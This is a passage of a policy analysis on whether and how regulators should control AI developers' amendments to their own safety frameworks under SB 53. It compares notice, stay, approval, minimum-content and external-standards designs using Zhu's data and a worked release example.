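Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared commitments across twelve revisions. Eight of the revisions came with an account by the company. For each material change in those eight, Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of the changes, the reader would not, and for 30% the account didn't mention the type of commitment involved. Readers would have missed 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a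 threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The coders agreed least about whether an account had identified a change clearly or only partly, so the 64% figure is less reliable than the general finding that readers miss a lot. Zhu also warns against inferring that companies meant to hide anything, since the staff who write these accounts may be more eager to describe what they added.

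Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would provide most of this information. For one Anthropic revision, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, whereas the company's prose accounts left two of them unclear. Such a list would raise r with little effort and without delaying any change. SB 53 already requires developers to justify material changes, but this hasn't obviously helped. Readers would have missed 60% of the changes in revisions before January 2026 and 67% in later ones, though this compares only three revisions with five.

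### One amendment under five designs

A law could go further and control when a change takes effect. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to pause the release of any model above a danger threshold until an outside laboratory has verified the model's safeguard. On 1 March 2027, the developer has a model above the threshold, and verification will take six weeks. The developer wants to release the model on 10 March, so it amends the framework to require a published risk report instead of a pause.

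The table compares five designs. It assumes that a regulator with the power to approve changes takes 60 days to decide. If the developer kept its original promise, it could release the model on 12 April.

| Design | Earliest release under the new text | Work for the regulator | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication within 30 days afterwards | 10 March | None beforehand | A harmful change takes effect before anyone can object |
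| Publication before the change takes effect | 10 March | None beforehand | A harmful change still takes effect, but openly |
| Ten working days' notice, with a power to stay the change for 90 days | 15 March, or 13 June after a stay | A quick look at every change and a full review of a few | Staff miss a harmful change before the deadline |
| Approval only for reductions in protection | 30 April, if the regulator agrees | A full review of reductions and spot checks of the rest | The developer misclassifies a reduction, or the regulator refuses a sensible one |
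| Approval of every change | 30 April, if the regulator agrees | A full review of everything | Improvements have to wait too |

The first row assumes that an amendment takes effect when the developer adopts it, which is uncertain under SB 53. Requiring developers to publish amendments before they take effect would settle that question, but a developer that published on 9 March could still release the model the next day. A minimum notice period of, say, two weeks would give customers, staff and journalists time to object while the company could still reconsider.

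The usefulness of a power to stay changes depends on the grounds for using it. The American futures regulator can ultimately object to a rule only if the rule is unlawful. If an AI law set no minimum standard for frameworks, a developer could lawfully replace a promised pause with a risk report, and an AI regulator with only that ground for objecting would have to allow the change. To block it, the regulator would need a safety ground, such as a finding that the change makes catastrophic harm materially more likely.

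A regulator with such a ground might rarely have to refuse anything. A 90-day stay would last longer than the six-week verification, so the developer would probably finish verifying the safeguard and release the model on 12 April. A 60-day approval process would have the same effect. But a slow regulator would block sensible changes in the same way, without having to explain what was wrong with them.

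Waiting wouldn't resolve the dispute if nobody yet knew how to build the promised safeguard. Anthropic faced this problem with protection against the most capable state hackers. A regulator would have to either approve the weaker text and share responsibility for it, or hold back one company while competitors that had never made the promise continued.

If only reductions needed approval, the developer would presumably argue that a public risk report tells people more than a private pause does, so the framework as a whole is no less effective. A regulator should be able to reject that argument because the old commitment kept an unverified model off the market, and a report doesn't. But the developer would still be the first to decide whether the change needed approval, as at San Onofre. The law could reduce this problem by listing changes that always count as reductions, such as removing a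 condition on release, raising a danger threshold or replacing "will" with "may".

Zhu's data give a rough idea of the workload. The twelve revisions contained about 480 material changes, or 40 each. About 230 of these were reductions, meaning that they weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. A regulator that reviewed only reductions would have about half as many changes to consider, but it would still have to look at every revision because all twelve contained at least one reduction. At ten revisions a year and one working day per change, reviewing everything would occupy about two officials and reviewing only reductions about one. One day is optimistic for a change like the one from a pause to a report, which could easily take weeks to assess.

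Requiring approval for every change seems hard to justify, because more than half of the changes added or strengthened commitments. Delaying those would not protect anyone.

### Why let developers amend freely?

The main argument for allowing changes without approval is that nobody knows enough to settle the rules in advance. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report. Governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Their answer is the California Report's "trust but verify" approach. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has a similar worry about early regulation, told 80,000 Hours that we might "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the future we were trying to avoid.

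This is a good reason not to write detailed tests into a statute, but a weaker objection to an approval rule that covers only reductions. Suppose a developer discovers that its test for biological risk measures the wrong thing. It could add a better test the same day and would need approval only to stop running the old one. It would have to run both tests for 60 days while it waited. That would be expensive for some tests, but much better than going 60 days without a working test.

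Sometimes following the old rule is dangerous. A framework might require the company to publish full test results, and staff might realise that the next set would help someone build a weapon. The company should be able to depart from its rule at once. A law could allow this for a limited time if the company told the regulator the same day. The old rule would then return unless the regulator approved the change.

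It is also unclear how often developers weaken commitments because they have learned something. Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments reduced them. If developers were correcting honest mistakes in both directions, one might expect a more even split. But the 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, and with those included, slightly under half of all material changes were reductions. A company might also replace a clumsy promise with a better one, which would appear in the data as a removal and an addition. As Stelling and colleagues observe, outsiders can't tell whether a change reflects learning or weakening unless the company gives its reasons. An approval process would at least require the developer to show a regulator what it had learned.

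A shortage of skilled staff is a harder objection to answer. Semafor reported that METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. OpenAI paid for them. A regulator wouldn't need an investigation on this scale to see that a developer had deleted a commitment to pause, but it might need one to decide whether a new safeguard was as good as the old one. It could charge the developer for the work, but it would still have to compete with developers for experts.

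Officials could also use an approval power for purposes other than safety. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, argued that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme was really an involuntary licensing system. Ball pointed out that the administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and that OpenAI had apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Officials with a vague power to reject safety frameworks could similarly pressure a company they disliked. Written criteria, a deadline, published reasons and a right of appeal would limit this, although each would also slow the process or make it easier for a developer to contest.

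Requiring approval wouldn't guarantee compliance either. In the numerical example, a developer that can't amend its promise would still break it, because keeping it means a delay that costs $10 million, while the expected penalty is $0.2 million. California would need higher fines or a better chance of detecting breaches before an approval rule did much good.

### Would developers promise less?

The best argument against requiring approval is probably that a developer may decide not to make a commitment it can't easily withdraw. The incentive model can be extended to show how this would happen.

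Suppose a promise to pause would bring a developer $3 million in goodwill from customers and staff. The promise has a 50% chance of later becoming inconvenient, in which case keeping it would cost $10 million and amending it $2 million. Fines are high enough to rule out a breach. If the developer can amend freely, the promise has an expected cost of $1 million and is worth making. If a regulator would refuse any amendment, the expected cost rises to $5 million and the developer doesn't make the promise.

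But the public would lose less than it seems to, because requiring approval would mainly get rid of promises that were going to fail. If this developer could amend its framework freely, it would drop its promise whenever keeping it became burdensome, which is when the public would most need it.

A written commitment has some value even if a company can drop it without approval. If the company openly abandons it, outsiders get a warning they wouldn't otherwise have had. Employees can also cite it in internal arguments, and some executives would keep it out of conviction even when the company would gain by breaking it. An approval rule would discourage these executives from putting their intentions in writing.

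Requiring approval would also restrict the most cautious developers most, because a developer that had promised little would have few commitments to weaken. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a legal framework alongside a voluntary one, which suggests that companies are already more careful about what they write when it has legal force. A stricter rule on amendments would presumably widen the gap between the two documents.

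Time limits could make it less risky for developers to make safety commitments. For example, a developer might commit to outside testing for twelve months. It would need approval to weaken the commitment during that time, but could then renew it or let it lapse. The public would know how long it could rely on the promise. However, developers could still choose to promise nothing.

### Minimum content and models already under test

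Legislators could prevent developers from promising too little by setting minimum content for every framework. For example, a law could bar a developer from selling a model above its danger threshold until an outside laboratory has verified the safeguards. Replacing the pause with a risk report would then be illegal, and no official would have to review the amendment. The developer could still change anything above the minimum.

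A minimum would also apply to the least cautious developer in the jurisdiction, which weakens the argument that a company can't pause while its rivals continue, though it wouldn't bind developers abroad. The minimum would have to cover the danger threshold too, because a developer that set its own threshold could raise it to avoid the pause.

Several critics of SB 53 favour minimum standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that a large developer could comply by writing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't consider them important. ARI also complains that a developer can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". It wants federal agencies to be able to start a formal standard-setting process that draws on the best practices in companies' own commitments. That approach would use what the industry has learned, but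 it could discourage new commitments, since a voluntary promise might become a legal duty. The most cautious developer might welcome such a duty, because its competitors would have to match its practices. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, lists three gaps in current law: weak minimum standards, no independent verification, and no barrier to weakening commitments. In practice, it is hard to decide what the minimum should be. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules quickly become outdated and can encourage box-ticking. Minimum rules about procedure would probably age better than technical ones. A law can require someone outside the company to verify a safeguard without specifying how good the safeguard must be or which test to run.

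The law could address the 10 March release with a procedural rule that a developer must follow the text in force when it began testing a model, unless a later text is stricter. The amendment replacing a pause with a risk report would then apply only to the next model. The Attorney General could enforce the rule mainly by comparing dates, without judging whether the new text was better or worse overall. The rule would have kept Anthropic's older security standard in place for Claude Opus 4.

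The rule depends on knowing when a model is new. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers already update their models' weights almost weekly and may soon train them continuously. A developer could claim that each update was a new model and so fell under the new text. It could also amend its framework the day before testing began. Dating a model from the start of its training would prevent the second tactic, but it wouldn't help with a model whose training never ended.

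Some exceptions would also be necessary, because a developer might discover partway through testing that a required test was defective. Prior approval looks most worthwhile for these exceptions. The regulator would have to review only proposals to weaken the rules for a model already under test, which are the changes most likely to come from a wish to release that model. For changes that apply only to later models, advance notice would probably be enough if the regulator could stay a change and the law set minimum content for frameworks. A small agency could manage that, and legislators could extend its approval powers once it had more experience.

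Few writers on these laws propose requiring approval for individual changes. Gallagher objects strongly to letting companies weaken their frameworks freely, but she would have someone else write the standards. The summary of the Carnegie report calls for a stronger system of evaluation and better incident reporting, and takes no position on approval. Zhu wants a complete list of changes. Schuett and colleagues come closest to supporting approval, since they are confident that regulators can judge company practices.

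### Letting someone else write the rules

The self-amendment problem largely disappears if someone other than the developer writes the framework. Gallagher's model is American accounting, where a private non-profit body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A listed company that dislikes a standard can't replace it by publishing its own version with a justification.

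Companies can still lobby whoever writes the rules. In 1994, after opposition from business and Congress, the accounting board dropped a plan to make companies count employee stock options as an expense. It took another decade to impose the rule. An AI standards board would face similar pressure from companies that understood the technology better than its staff did. Accountants also had centuries of bookkeeping practice to draw on, whereas tests for dangerous AI capabilities are only a few years old.

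A standards board could begin by overseeing how auditors work. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposes such bodies, noting that government projects in the United States and Britain had concentrated on how to evaluate models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors test developers' claims and compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. Its four levels of assurance range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. An auditor that applied outside standards could criticise a developer for replacing a pause with a risk report, even if the developer had followed its new framework.

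Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for regulatory markets would have several competing private regulators write the rules. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license the regulators to work out how to achieve them. Developers would choose a regulator and follow its rules. Competition should encourage better methods, but a developer that couldn't amend a rule might be able to move to a regulator without that rule. The government would therefore need to control switching, perhaps by banning it while a model was being tested, and to withdraw the licences of regulators whose rules didn't achieve the required results.

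Ball's 2025 proposal is a voluntary version of this idea. He argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly and would be a poor choice politically. Under his plan, the government would authorise private bodies to certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. The private bodies would certify whole companies instead of individual models, so they could examine internal processes that a model test would miss.

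In the incentive model, this could raise r without banning amendments. A developer that replaced its pause with a report might lose its certificate and the legal protection that comes with it, which could be worth far more than $10 million. But the plan is voluntary, so a developer could leave if the rules became too demanding. It might also look for a lenient certifier, although Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete.

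Ball is much less critical of SB 53 than Gallagher. According to her article, he thinks its lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. He advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, though he writes that his June 2026 post doesn't represent the company's views. Commenters at Hyperdimensional say he concedes that checking a laboratory against a framework it wrote itself is circular, and that he expects standards to converge with experience. That may happen, but companies can also converge on weaker promises.

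California has adopted a limited version of private oversight. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. An audited developer can cite the audit in court if it is sued over harm from its AI, but the audit doesn't settle whether the developer is liable. This is a much smaller reward than the protection Ball proposed, and developers may see little reason to accept a demanding auditor for it.

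The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for choosing these organisations. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered agencies to recommend by 16 November whether to make independent verification mandatory and whether to place auditors inside companies. The draft Great American AI Act would go further by requiring frontier developers to hire a licensed organisation for regular audits, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

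California's criteria for approving auditors could affect amendments even though SB 813 doesn't regulate them. The state could refuse to approve an auditor that checks a developer only against its latest framework. It could also require auditors to compare the latest framework with the previous one and report every commitment that was weakened or removed. The developer could still amend its pause commitment, but an auditor would review the change, and the auditor's report might later reach a court.
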